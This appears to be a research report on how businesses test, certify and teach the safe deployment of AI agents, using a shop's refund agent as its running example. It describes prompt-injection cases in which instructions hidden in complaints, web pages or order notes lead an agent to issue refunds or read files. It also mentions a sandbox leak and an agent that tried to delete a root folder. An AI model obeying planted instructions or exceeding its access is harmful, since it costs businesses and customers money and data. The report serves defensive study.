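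Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, ran fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. One set of tasks covered general research and file handling, and the other simulated airline customer service, including refunds, cancellations and changed bookings. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly, and more on customer service than on general tasks. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a problem.

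The researchers also made tools fail at random, renamed data fields and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models coped well with the broken tools and renamed fields. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, but how much varied widely between models. For example, a refund agent might handle "I want my money back" correctly but mishandle "please reverse the charge".

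Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer service tasks for every model, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. This is the most relevant finding for the shop, but it comes from a small test. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They used a single software setup for each set of tasks, and a model judged the violations. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

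They recommend requiring more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be useful to an employee who checks its drafts. If nobody checked its work, the same agent would mishandle about ten of every hundred refund requests.

Common testing tools don't make repeated runs easy to interpret. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that ordinary frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to handle outputs that vary, and calls for checking the results of many runs together. *AgentAssay* (2026) finds a similar gap in tools made for language models, including promptfoo, which AWS suggests to its customers. The paper promotes a competing tool but acknowledges that one existing product, agentrial, runs agents repeatedly and calculates confidence intervals.

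### What builders test in practice

Hasan and colleagues examined the tests in 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. They collected about 127,000 test functions (short programs that each check one behaviour) and classified a random sample of 759 by hand.

Around 1% of the tests targeted prompts, and about 5% targeted the part where the model interprets a goal and plans what to do. In older machine-learning software, 24–30% of testing goes to the model. Tools and similar resources, together with workflows, took up most of the testing effort. Tools and similar resources alone accounted for 30% of tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. Only about 1% of application tests, and no framework tests, used DeepEval, a tool in which a model judges the answer.

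More than a fifth of the tests replaced some component with a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. This is normal in software testing and keeps tests fast and repeatable. But if the stand-in replaces the model, the test will pass whatever the real model would have done, so a shop could have hundreds of passing tests and still not know how its agent reads a complaint.

There are good reasons for these priorities. Ordinary code is easy to test, and a bug in the refund tool can cost as much as a bad decision by the model. Hasan and colleagues also counted only conventional test functions in Python files, so they would have missed evaluations that developers keep elsewhere, and a single one of those might run hundreds of conversations.

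*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked more widely, at 157 open-source agent projects. It found conventional tests in 87% of them and tests of safety or security in 61%. Half had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or attack exercise, so the number of test functions understates how much testing developers do. But only eight projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In 45 projects, the researchers found a possible path from untrusted text to an action by the agent. The testing figures record only whether a project has any test of each kind, not how good the tests are.

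Many of the safety tests check limits around the model, such as a block that stops a browser agent from opening a forbidden site. These tests are useful because they remain valid when the model changes. But they work only if the limit covers every way the agent could take the forbidden action, and Dai and colleagues found that projects often offer several ways to do the same thing without applying the same controls to each.

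Even the ordinary code has large gaps. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the code that handles a model's output in ten popular agents. This code turns the model's text into actions, so a mistake in it can do harm even if the model was right. For example, if the model correctly requests a refund of "89,00" euros, the code might drop the comma and pay €8,900.

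On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests caught 34% of them. Results varied widely between projects. The tests ran 93% of these lines in Kimi Code, a coding agent, but 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent. The rest of the code was not much better tested, so builders don't seem to be neglecting this part in particular. Xiong and colleagues also wrote a tool that generates tests, which found 88 previously unknown bugs in the agents. Developers had confirmed 69 of the tool's findings by the time the paper came out.

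All three studies cover open-source projects, and companies may test their private agents more thoroughly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and twenty interviews, reports that teams get reliability mainly from the design of the whole system. For example, a shop can cap refunds at €200 and test the cap with ordinary code.

The prompt and the model need a different kind of test. Hasan and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever either changes. The shop could take twenty old complaints, add a hostile instruction to some, and run each fifteen times with the dummy refund tool from its guardrail test. If all 300 runs succeed, the agent is probably consistent on those twenty complaints. But those are only twenty examples of what customers write, so the shop would learn more from adding new complaints than from rerunning the old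 ones.

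## What certification exams for agent builders test

Someone at the shop or a consultancy it hires has to know that a refund agent needs tests like these. Employers often look for a certificate as evidence of that knowledge, and several vendors run exams for people who build agents on their platforms. An *exam blueprint* is the published list of an exam's subjects and the share of the score each carries. A larger share for one subject leaves less for the others, so the blueprint is a fairly good guide to what the vendor thinks matters most.

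### Safety, oversight and testing by weight

NVIDIA and AWS each run one exam of this kind at what they call professional level. Anthropic runs two, Foundations and the more advanced Professional, for "architects" who design systems around its Claude models.

| Exam | Questions | Safety | Human oversight | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, agentic AI | 60–70 | 5%, about 3 questions | 5%, about 3 | 13%, 8 or 9 |
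| AWS, generative AI developer | 65 scored | 20%, or 13 | No separate weight | 11%, about 7 |
| Anthropic, Foundations | 60 | No separate weight | No separate weight | No separate weight |
| Anthropic, Professional | 63 | 14%, about 9 | Part of the safety domain | 16%, about 10 |

The first two rows come from guides that NVIDIA and AWS publish openly. Anthropic marked its Foundations guide confidential, but jc-aiwiki's *official exam guide* reproduces its contents, and CloudThat's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide* gives the same weights. For the Professional exam, Educative's *What This Exam Tests* summarises the version that took effect in July 2026.

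NVIDIA's study guide and exam page list different weights for deployment and monitoring. The weights add up to 92% in the study guide and 98% on the exam page. The weights for the three subjects in the table are the same in both.

The testing column is less relevant to safety than it looks. NVIDIA's evaluation objectives cover benchmarks, user feedback and the trade-off between accuracy and speed, but not attacking an agent to see how it responds. AWS's testing section includes troubleshooting, and Anthropic's includes cutting costs. A candidate could answer all of these questions correctly without knowing how to test whether a hostile complaint can trigger a refund.

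Microsoft's exam for agent architects, AB-100, is harder to compare. According to Open Exam Prep, Microsoft divides it into planning, designing and deploying, gives deploying 40–45% of the weight, and does not publish the number of questions. MeasureUp's *Microsoft Practice Test AB-100* lists agent security and governance, responsible AI and compliance under a single heading, which has no weight of its own.

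### Passing without the safety questions

AWS uses *compensatory scoring*, which means a strong result in one section can make up for a weak one in another. Candidates need 750 points overall, on a scale from 100 to 1,000. AWS says they "do not need to achieve a passing score in each section".

AWS doesn't state how many correct answers earn a 750, and the number may vary because AWS adjusts scores for the difficulty of each exam version. If scores rose evenly from no correct answers to all correct, a 750 would require 47 of the 65 scored questions, or 72%. A candidate who guessed at all thirteen safety questions would get about three right, if each had four options and one correct answer, and would then need 44 of the other 52, or 85%. That is a high mark, but an experienced cloud developer who had never thought much about safety might reach it.

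Anthropic's Professional exam works the same way, according to Educative. NVIDIA's guide and exam page include neither a pass mark nor a rule about sections. A candidate who got every safety question wrong in NVIDIA's exam would lose only about 5% of the marks.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for scoring exams as a whole, because a separate pass mark for one section is unreliable when the section has few questions. NVIDIA's safety section has three. Someone who knows half the safety material has a one in eight chance of getting all three right (0.5³), and someone who knows 90% of it has a 27% chance of getting at least one wrong. A separate pass mark for that section would therefore give many candidates the wrong result. It would work better for AWS's thirteen safety questions.

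So a pass shows that someone earned enough points across the whole exam, and an employer can't tell from the certificate how many of those points came from safety. An employer could ask to see the score report, which may help a little. AWS sometimes includes a rough classification for each section, and Educative says Anthropic's Professional report gives the percentage correct in each domain. But AWS advises caution with section results, and Anthropic's Professional exam has about nine safety questions, so one lucky guess would raise the safety percentage by about eleven points.

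### NVIDIA's five safety objectives

NVIDIA lists five objectives under "Safety, Ethics, and Compliance" in its study guide, which are, in slightly simpler words:

1. Design and enforce system security and audit trails.
2. Add guardrails for privacy and company policy.
3. Reduce bias and toxicity in outputs.
4. Deploy safety measures in layers, such as filters and procedures for escalation.
5. Comply with licences and regulations.

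The second, third and fifth would do little to stop a prompt injection in a customer's complaint, because the refund agent could pay the attacker while using polite, unbiased language and following the privacy rules. The first and fourth could cover such an attack, but they are so broad that a candidate could prepare for them without hearing of it.

Prompt injection, sandboxes, isolation, least privilege and rollback don't appear anywhere in the guide. The closest objectives are about retrying failed steps and keeping versions of an agent in production. NVIDIA calls the guide an overview, so some exam questions may go beyond it, and some of the linked readings may describe attacks. But a candidate who used the guide as a checklist would have no reason to study the failures that emptied PocketOS's database or led to customer records being taken from Salesforce.

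NVIDIA knows about prompt injection, because its researchers tested a research agent against it. The exam is supposed to qualify people to build such agents.

Four of the ten suggested readings on safety are about NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to AI applications. The others include a US regulator's page on AI in medical devices, a set of principles for ethical design, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The guide is dated September 2025. By then, the European Union had adopted the final Act, in 2024, after substantial changes. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, which aren't in the proposal, had taken effect in August 2025. A candidate who studied the proposal for the fifth objective would therefore learn an outdated version of the law.

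Human oversight has its own heading and four objectives. One is to let people oversee the agent and intervene. The other three concern intuitive interfaces, feedback that improves the agent, and explanations of its reasoning. These are useful, but a person with a clear interface and a full explanation can still approve a dangerous command without reading it, as most of Anthropic's hired testers did.

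### Safety content under other headings

These exams contain more safety material than the weights of their safety sections suggest. NVIDIA puts its objective on NeMo Guardrails in the section on its own platform, which counts for another 7% of the exam. AWS spreads safety more widely. Tutorials Dojo's *AWS Certified Generative AI Developer Professional Certification AIP-C01 Exam Guide* (2025) reproduces AWS's list of skills, and several that matter most for agents are outside the safety section.

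| Measure | What AWS expects candidates to know | Section of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Detecting it, cleaning inputs, automated attack tests | Safety |
| Isolation | Private network connections to AWS services | Safety |
| Least privilege | Narrow access to models, and permissions that limit what an AI workflow can reach | Implementation |
| Stopping an agent | Stopping conditions and time limits | Implementation |
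| Human approval | Steps for review and approval | Implementation |
| Rollback | Undoing a failed deployment | Model integration; implementation |
| Testing agents | How often they complete tasks and how well they use tools | Testing |

AWS's skill list is much closer to what a deployer needs than NVIDIA's, and someone who had mastered all of it would be well prepared to build a refund agent. But "rollback" there means returning software or a model to an earlier version after a bad release, which wouldn't bring back a customer's order table. The list has nothing on restoring data that an agent has deleted.

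The skills on filtering cover harmful user inputs and harmful outputs. A guardrail attached to a Bedrock agent checks user inputs and outputs but skips what the agent reads from its tools. A candidate could learn the filtering skills without learning that the guardrail has this limit.

The safety section also covers more than its thirteen questions can test. Its fifteen skills include bias measurement, records of where data came from, and documents describing a model's limits. One skill concerns prompt injection. AWS doesn't publish weights for single skills, and one question can touch on several, so it is quite possible to pass without seeing a question on prompt injection.

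### Rules in code, not in prompts

Anthropic's Foundations exam has no safety section, but it covers one of the most useful safety lessons in any of these exams: rules that must always hold should be enforced in code.

The exam has six scenarios, and one is a customer support agent much like the shop's. It can look up customers and orders, issue refunds and pass a case to a person. In a sample question reproduced by jc-aiwiki, the agent skips the step that identifies the customer in 12% of cases and goes straight to the order, using whatever name the customer gave. It sometimes opens the wrong account as a result. Candidates choose between several fixes:

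- The developer could strengthen the instructions or add worked examples to the prompt. Both would probably reduce the 12%, but the model could still skip the step.
- A classifier could decide which tools the agent gets for each request. This controls which tools are available, but not the order in which the agent uses them.
- The developer could write code that blocks the order lookup and the refund until the identity check has returned a verified customer.

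The last answer is correct. If the code works, the agent can't issue a refund through that tool before the check, however the model interprets the conversation. The shop's €200 limit is the same kind of rule. Anthropic's task list includes using a hook that intercepts the tool call to block refunds above a threshold, and sending those cases to a person.

In another of Anthropic's sample questions, an agent passes easy cases to staff but tries to settle difficult exceptions by itself. The best first step there is to put clear criteria and examples in the prompt rather than write code, because the agent has to judge whether a case is unusual, which is hard to write as a fixed rule. The agent's stated confidence would be a poor guide, since models are often confident about hard cases they get wrong.

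Several other tasks would help the shop. Candidates should know that an overall accuracy of 97% can hide poor results on one type of document, and that people should check samples of each type before they reduce human review. Candidates should also know to give each agent only the tools its role needs. Anthropic recommends this mainly because an agent chooses less reliably among eighteen tools than among four or five, but the limit also reduces what an attacker can do.

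The exam tasks that jc-aiwiki reproduces don't cover prompt injection, sandboxes or recovering deleted data. Each candidate gets four of the six scenarios at random, so one in three never sees the support agent scenario, though questions about enforcing rules could come up in the others. A hook, like the tool guardrails in OpenAI's kit, covers only the tools it is attached to.

The Professional exam tests similar reasoning about permissions. Educative gives an example question, in the style of Anthropic's samples, about a support agent that can read tickets, draft replies, issue refunds and delete accounts. Staff need only the first two. The right answer is to remove the refund and deletion tools. Logging would record misuse only after it happened, a confirmation step would still leave the agent with the dangerous tools, and a larger model might follow instructions better but would have the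 same access.

This is good advice, but the shop's problem is harder than the question because its agent needs the tool to issue refunds. The shop would have to limit the refund amount and which orders the tool can reach. Least privilege belongs to the exam's integration section, which carries 19%, so the 14% for governance and safety understates the exam's total safety content here too.

The questions are also fairly predictable. jc-aiwiki tells candidates that when a business rule must hold, the answer is always code and never a prompt. Educative warns that "add logging", "add a confirmation" and "use a bigger model" are rarely the right answers to questions about removing a risk. Someone who has memorised these hints may pick the right option without being able to build it. Each question describes the fault and lists the possible fixes, which is help that deployers may not get in practice.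 For example, nobody had told PocketOS that a token for managing web addresses could delete its database.

### How vendors and employers describe a pass

NVIDIA says its certificate "validates a candidate's ability to architect, develop, deploy, and govern" advanced agents, with a focus that includes ethical safeguards. The exam has about three questions on safety and three on oversight, which is limited evidence for such a broad claim. AWS more modestly says its exam validates the ability to integrate models into applications, and it lists security and responsible AI as one of several tasks.

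Companies that sell training go further than AWS. Fast Lane tells employers in *AWS Certified Generative AI Developer* that the certificate is a reliable way to identify developers who can build production systems "while maintaining security and cost efficiency". A pass may well be evidence of general competence with AWS, but it isn't reliable evidence about security, because a candidate can make up for a poor security result in other parts of the exam.

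Anthropic makes the broadest claim. Its *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* says a certificate establishes that someone "has demonstrated the skills their role demands". The claim has some support, because candidates prove their identity and take the exam under supervision, and Anthropic engineers helped design the questions. A supervised exam is better evidence of skill than a record of having watched a course. But it can't establish skills it doesn't test, and the exam for Foundations architects doesn't seem to test whether they can defend an agent against prompt injection.

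Anthropic also says it matched the credentials to roles so that buyers know what a certified person was tested on. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, an FAQ from the exam's launch, says only the company's partners could get the study guide. A shop that wanted to check what its consultant had learned would have had to ask the consultant or rely on an unofficial copy of the guide.

Large employers have adopted these certificates quickly. Anthropic reports that more than 36,000 consultants at over 1,300 organisations have passed since March 2026, and that firms are prioritising certification when they hire. Accenture has committed to 50,000 certified staff and PwC to 30,000.

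Firms also have a commercial reason to collect certificates. At launch, Anthropic said the exam would not affect a firm's standing as a partner, but the top tier of its partner network now requires 1,000 certified people, 100 customers across three regions and 15 public customer endorsements. None of these requirements concerns how the firm's agents have behaved. A consultancy that needs 200 more certificates to reach the top tier will probably train its staff for the exam, and they will learn about as much about safety as the exam covers.

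### Evidence that certified staff deploy agents more safely

In their exam guides and announcements, NVIDIA, AWS and Anthropic offer no evidence about what people do after they are certified. Anthropic's figures count people who passed. AWS says professionals set its passing standard using accepted industry practice, and Educative describes a formal study behind Anthropic's pass mark. Setting a pass mark this way helps a vendor decide how much a candidate should know, but it doesn't show how certified people go on to work.

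Studying for these exams plausibly helps developers build safer agents. A developer who has worked through the question about the skipped identity check may well remember it when writing a refund tool. But comparing incidents between certified and uncertified developers wouldn't show whether studying helped, because many certified people work at large consultancies that also have security teams and careful clients. A vendor could learn more by asking both groups to build the same refund agent, attacking the agents, and publishing how many attacks succeeded in each group.

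Practical exams come closer to measuring what people can do. Amazon says its certifications show that someone understands the concepts, while its *microcredentials* show that they can perform specific tasks. Microcredential candidates repair faults in a live AWS environment and answer no multiple-choice questions. According to Credly's page for the *AWS Agentic AI Demonstrated* badge, holders completed timed challenges in which they repaired and improved Bedrock agents and Bedrock Guardrails. AWS has since updated the lab to cover parts of AgentCore, including its gateway.

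Repairing a guardrail in a working system demonstrates more skill than picking its name in a multiple-choice question. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether candidates must attack the agent after the repair, so a buyer can't tell whether the certification covers attacks such as an instruction hidden in an order note.

Certificates also go out of date. Anthropic's Professional certificate lasts twelve months, and holders can renew it with a free, unsupervised assessment. AWS lets people extend a certification by a year through training and practical labs, without retaking the exam. NVIDIA's lasts two years, which is a long time in this field. AWS closed the gap in its sandbox six months after AgentCore became generally available, and Anthropic replaced human approval as Claude Code's default in August 2026. A certificate earned before those changes is no evidence that its holder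 knows about them.

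## What vendors' and public courses teach about agent safety

A developer at the shop may never take one of these exams, but could easily learn to build agents from a free course. Courses also supply working code, so someone who starts building a refund agent soon after finishing one will probably begin with one of its exercises, with only the protections that exercise includes.

Microsoft's *AI Agents for Beginners* is a set of eighteen lessons on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By April 2026, it had 56,600 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 19,600 personal copies, according to Star History's *microsoft/ai-agents-for-beginners*. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, describes its own free course in *Welcome to the AI Agents Course*. More than 100,000 people had signed up for that course by July 2025, according to *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025), a review of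 one of its exercises for the security company NCC Group. These figures measure interest in the courses, and many of those people may never have reached a lesson on safety.

DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, offers two relevant courses. Its founder, Andrew Ng, teaches *Agentic AI*, which has 31 video lessons. Hugging Face staff teach the 44-minute *Building Code Agents with Hugging Face smolagents*. AWS covers safety in *Gen AI Dev- Safe User Interactions with Gen AI Applications*, one part of a longer series on Coursera.

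### Where safety comes in five courses

| Course | Place and length of safety | Prompt injection | Limits on the agent's access | Tests for failure | Real incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Lesson 6 of 18, then parts of 16 to 18 | Described in lesson 6, but not by that name | Recommended in lesson 6, whose exercise uses no tools | Lesson 16, before release | None in lessons 6 and 18 |
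| Hugging Face | No unit of its own | Not in the syllabus | A short list of permitted Python packages, which later exercises extend | Optional unit | Not in the syllabus |
| *Building Code Agents with Hugging Face smolagents* | Fourth of seven videos, 9 minutes | Not in the lesson list | Sandboxing | 6 minutes, with monitoring | Not in the lesson list |
| *Agentic AI* | Not among its stated aims | Not among its stated aims | A recommendation to use a sandbox | From module 1 | Not among its stated aims |
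| AWS | Third part, after the part on agents, 2 hours | Aims cover input filtering without naming it | Not among its stated aims | Model evaluation is a listed skill | Not among its stated aims |

Some of these answers may understate what the courses teach, since a lecturer can discuss an attack or incident that isn't in the syllabus.

Ng's course introduces evaluation unusually early, as the seventh lesson of the first module and before the module on tools, according to a learner's list of the lessons, *Agentic AI by Andrew Ng at DeepLearning.ai* (2025). Hugging Face leaves it to an optional unit, *AI Agent Observability & Evaluation*, which it recommends to people who deploy agents. But evaluation in these courses, as in NVIDIA's exam, mostly means measuring how well an agent does its job, not how it responds to attacks.

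Ng also recommends running agents' code in a sandbox such as Docker, which keeps a program in a separate container. A learner who reported this advice on the course forum, in *Recommendations and/or best practices on sandbox software to use when running Agents*, asked how such software stops an agent from connecting to malicious websites and whether users have to set that up themselves. These are good questions, because AWS's sandbox for AgentCore let data out through address lookups for months.

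### Microsoft's safety lessons

Microsoft's main safety lesson, *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, defines safety as the agent performing "as designed". This is too narrow because the design itself can be unsafe, for example if it lets a refund agent open every customer's orders.

The first method Microsoft teaches is writing a good *system message*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The learner describes a travel agent in a few lines and asks a model to expand the description. The expanded version covers flights, seat preferences and a friendly tone, but sets no limit on what the agent may spend or cancel. Even if it did, the limit would only be an instruction, which the model might not follow. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), by Microsoft's agent framework team, warns that defensive system prompts "fail silently" when an attack gets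 through.

The lesson then covers five threats and gives some sound advice, such as giving agents access only to the systems they need. Its advice on manipulated instructions is weaker. Microsoft suggests limiting the number of turns in a conversation because, it says, these attacks typically need frequent interaction. But a planted instruction can work the first time an agent reads it, as ForcedLeak did with a single web form. Microsoft treats poisoned data as a separate threat and recommends letting only trusted people change the data, but a shop can't accept complaints only from customers it trusts.

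Aalto University's *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use*, part of a public course in Finland, explains prompt injection more clearly. It gives one example in which the user types the hostile instruction and another in which a document contains it.

Microsoft's sample code for human approval asks for approval only after the model has finished its task. The program has a model write a four-line poem about the ocean, prints the poem, and then asks the user to approve or reject it. If the user rejects it, the program prints "Response rejected. Revising..." and ends without revising anything. A refund agent built this way would pay the customer before asking for approval, so a rejection couldn't stop the payment.

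An earlier sample, which Microsoft published on its community blog, was slightly better because the agent kept working until the user typed "APPROVE". But it too asked for approval only after each reply, so it wouldn't have stopped a refund either.

More useful material comes near the end of the course. According to *ai-agents-for-beginners*, an entry in Tessl's catalogue of software skills, lesson 16 covers human approval and tests that an agent must pass before release, and lesson 17 covers sandboxed tools. For a time, Microsoft listed the last lesson only as "Securing AI Agents" and "Coming Soon". That lesson, *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, now teaches one technique, which is to sign a record of each tool call so that an auditor can detect later changes.

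Microsoft acknowledges that a valid receipt doesn't prove that the action was right, that the agent followed the policy, or that nobody had manipulated its input. Even a fraudulent refund would get a valid receipt. Receipts would help the shop investigate the fraud, but a learner who chose the lesson for the words "Securing AI Agents" might reasonably have expected to learn how to prevent it.

### A first Hugging Face agent, step by step

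Hugging Face's course uses smolagents, the company's own library for building agents. The library's main type of agent is the *code agent*, which acts by writing and running short Python programs. In notes on the first unit, *Starting the Hugging Face Agents course*, the engineer Strick van Linschoten (2025) found the arguments for code agents solid but thought the agents seemed risky.

In Hugging Face's *Let's Create Our First Agent Using smolagents*, the learner builds one as follows:

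1. The learner copies a template app to their own Hugging Face account.
2. They create an access token that lets the app run models, and save it in the app's secret settings.
3. They edit a single file to give the agent tools, such as web search, an image generator or a function of their own.
4. They start the app. When someone asks a question, the model writes Python code, the app runs it, and the model reads the result. This can repeat for up to six steps.
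5. They share the app with friends and colleagues, then take a quiz and collect a certificate.

The template has several sensible safeguards. Learners use a token that can run models but doesn't give full control of the account, and they keep it out of the code. The agent can't loop forever. By default, the library only lets the model's code import Python packages on a short list, which leaves out the ones usually used to control the computer.

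If someone deployed the template unchanged, it would do little damage, because the agent's only tool returns its final answer. But the code doesn't require a login, so anyone who can open the page can use up the learner's allowance for running models.

The app also downloads and runs the image generator's code when it starts, using a setting called `trust_remote_code`. This is reasonable in the exercise because the course's own account publishes the tool. But the sample doesn't fix a version, so whoever controls the tool could change what the app runs. A later lesson uses the same setting to download whole agents, and a learner could easily get used to turning it on for strangers' code.

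Adding a tool changes the risk much more. Hugging Face encourages learners to "try to be creative here", and the shop's developer might add a refund tool. The list of permitted packages wouldn't limit refunds, because it restricts the code the model writes, not what the developer's tools do. The template's time-zone tool, for example, uses a package that isn't on the list. Any visitor could ask the agent for a refund, and the sample code has no identity check, maximum amount or approval step. If the agent could also search the web, an instruction on a page it found could trigger a refund too.

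### Extra packages in a later exercise

*Building Agents That Use Code*, in the second unit of Hugging Face's course, promises "sandboxed execution for security" and then shows learners how to permit more packages. Its example adds `datetime`, which is harmless and already allowed by default, so learners practise loosening a restriction for no benefit.

A later exercise adds more powerful packages. The agent looks for Batman filming locations and calculates how long a cargo plane would take to reach them. The code in Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* lets it search the web, open the pages it finds and use `pandas`, a package for working with tables. The version that Williams reviewed permitted six extra packages without a warning, apparently to keep the example short.

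Some of those packages can read and write files, which few learners would expect of tools for handling tables and numbers. An attacker who controlled part of the agent's input could therefore try to make the agent read private files or overwrite its own program. The attack didn't work every time in Williams's tests, but an attacker can keep trying. Williams recommends writing a narrow tool for each job instead, and running the model's code in a container or remote sandbox once the agent is deployed.

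Hugging Face gives much the same advice in its *smolagents documentation*, which says the only way to run model-written code securely is to isolate it from the local computer. The lesson links to a guide on secure execution, but a learner can complete the exercise without opening it, and the copied code contains no reminder.

### Whether safety can wait

Beginners have good reasons to start with a working agent. Prompt injection is hard to understand without having seen an agent read a web page and act on it. Osmani's *Lesson 10*, part of a public course, introduces guardrails after lessons on tools, knowledge bases and teams of agents, when learners know what could go wrong. A mistake in an exercise about party playlists would also do little harm.

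Practitioners often work in this order too. Yonatan Zunger, a deputy security chief at Microsoft, recommends building a prototype, trying prompts real users might give it, and turning the results into test cases. Vendors can also argue that they teach security elsewhere. Microsoft's *Implement security for AI* is a separate learning path, and Salesforce's *Know the risks when using AI agents* belongs to a module on threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system.

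But many learners won't get that far. Hugging Face awards a certificate for the first unit alone, which it expects to take three to four hours, and its full certificate doesn't require the unit on evaluation. Only people who already know they need security training will take a separate course on it.

Course exercises can also be mistaken for products. In *Hugging Face Agents Course*, shazaaad describes an agent built for the final assignment, which can search the web and open pages, as "production-ready". One learner's label doesn't show that a business uses the agent, but a colleague looking for a starting point might well believe the label. Microsoft warns in its security guidance that "permissions granted loosely at design time become exploitable surfaces at runtime."

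Hugging Face's short course with DeepLearning.AI, *Building Code Agents with Hugging Face smolagents*, is a good compromise because it teaches security right after learners build their first code agent. According to the lesson list, they spend eleven minutes on that agent and the next nine on running its code securely, before they build a research agent. Aymeric Roucher, one of the two teachers, also made the template for the longer course's first exercise. The longer course takes several weeks, so it has time for a lesson that fits into this 44-minute one.

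The order in which a course explains risks probably matters less than whether its sample code uses safe settings. A teacher can leave prompt injection until lesson ten if the code in lesson one already gives the agent narrow tools and runs its programs in a container. If that would make the first exercise too complicated, a one-line comment beside the risky setting would at least be copied along with the code.

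### Research on copied code and security training

Most of the relevant research predates agents. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) started with a handful of popular web-programming tutorials that contained security flaws. In 64,415 GitHub projects, they found 117 vulnerabilities that closely resembled the tutorials' code, or about one for every 550 projects. That share is small, but the search covered only a few tutorials.

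Copying from forums seems to have been much more common. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) examined 1.3 million Android apps and found that 15.4% contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 97.9% of those apps, at least one piece of that code was insecure. The method detects similar code, so some developers may have copied it from somewhere else.

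An experiment from the same period suggests why insecure examples are popular. In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) gave 54 Android developers programming tasks and controlled which sources they could consult. Those limited to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those limited to the official documentation, but more of their code worked. Course authors face a similar choice between security and ease of getting code to work when they write a first exercise.

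There is less evidence on training. In *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) studied 94 programs from secure-programming contests, in which many entrants had taken online security courses. They found vulnerabilities caused by a misunderstood security concept in 78% of the projects, and simple mistakes in 21%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the courses helped, but the training left large gaps in entrants' understanding of security.

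Developers may also fail to use what they know unless the task calls for it. In *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) hired freelancers to build part of a website. Like the students in earlier studies, the freelancers generally didn't store passwords securely unless the instructions asked them to. This is a reason to build safety into the exercise itself rather than describe it in another lesson.

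These studies cover phone apps, websites and passwords, and AI now writes much of the code that developers used to copy by hand. A coding agent might correct an insecure example or reproduce it, so we can't apply the old rates to agent courses. But a course can ask for security in the task with almost no extra work. The Hugging Face exercise could give learners a dummy refund tool and ask them to try to get a refund on somebody else's order before they share the app.

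## How thirty-five developers judged the risks of their agents

Documentation, courses and exams make an agent safer only if they change what its builders decide to do. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 developers at IBM about those decisions. They came from different product teams, and all built agents for other people to use. Seven worked on customer support, as a developer of the refund agent would.

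### A questionnaire, a ranking and a diagram

Before the interview, each developer described their agent and chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight that included privacy, reliability and accountability. They then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were to their agent. The risks came from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that two of the researchers had helped write.

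The interview lasted about an hour and had three parts.

1. The developer recalled a recent team discussion of a risk under each principle.
2. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order.
3. The developer chose a risk that the team had tried to reduce and drew a *bow-tie* diagram of it.

A bow-tie diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer adds preventive controls for the causes and protective controls for the consequences. The shop might put "refund on the wrong order" in the middle. One cause is that the agent misreads an order number, which the shop could guard against with code that checks whose order it is. One consequence is lost money, which a daily limit on total refunds would reduce. The diagram would be worth drawing before launch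 because it makes a cause with no control easy to spot.

IBM sells its own agent platform, watsonx, and the three people who coded the interviews worked at IBM, although they discussed the codes with authors outside the company. All 35 developers had already worked on agent risks, so they probably knew more about them than most builders do. They also had an AI ethics board and other product teams around them, so they were more like a vendor's staff than the boot shop's. The numbers below count the developers who raised each point, and others may have agreed without mentioning it.

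The selection of risks also affected the results. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. But developers could rank the effect on jobs only if they had first chosen the principle that covers human, social and environmental wellbeing, and only three did. That so few chose it is some evidence of low concern, but the rankings add little to that evidence. One of the three gave the top rank to the agent's effect on people's freedom to make their own choices.

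### What they worried about and what they fixed first

Nineteen developers worried about inaccurate models, especially because one error can lead to others when an agent works through several steps. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and fourteen mentioned leaks of confidential information. Eight worried that the agent would break its rules, which developers usually write into the prompt. One said these constraints "are not really constraints". Another developer's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on a computer.

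When they ranked risks, the developers mostly considered what would hurt the product. They mentioned the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), user adoption (13), failures in live use (12), regulation (11) and the company's business goals (9). These considerations often favour safety. For example, a developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards considered invented answers intolerable because they could cost users heavily.

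Developers could easily give a lower rank to attacks that hadn't happened yet. One developer put "exploit trust mismatch" last because it belonged much later on the product's road map. The catalogue defines this risk as an injection attack that gets past a trust boundary, but the paper describes the developer as thinking of users' trust in the agent, so it isn't clear which risk the developer meant. Six developers ranked "exploit trust mismatch", and none put it first.

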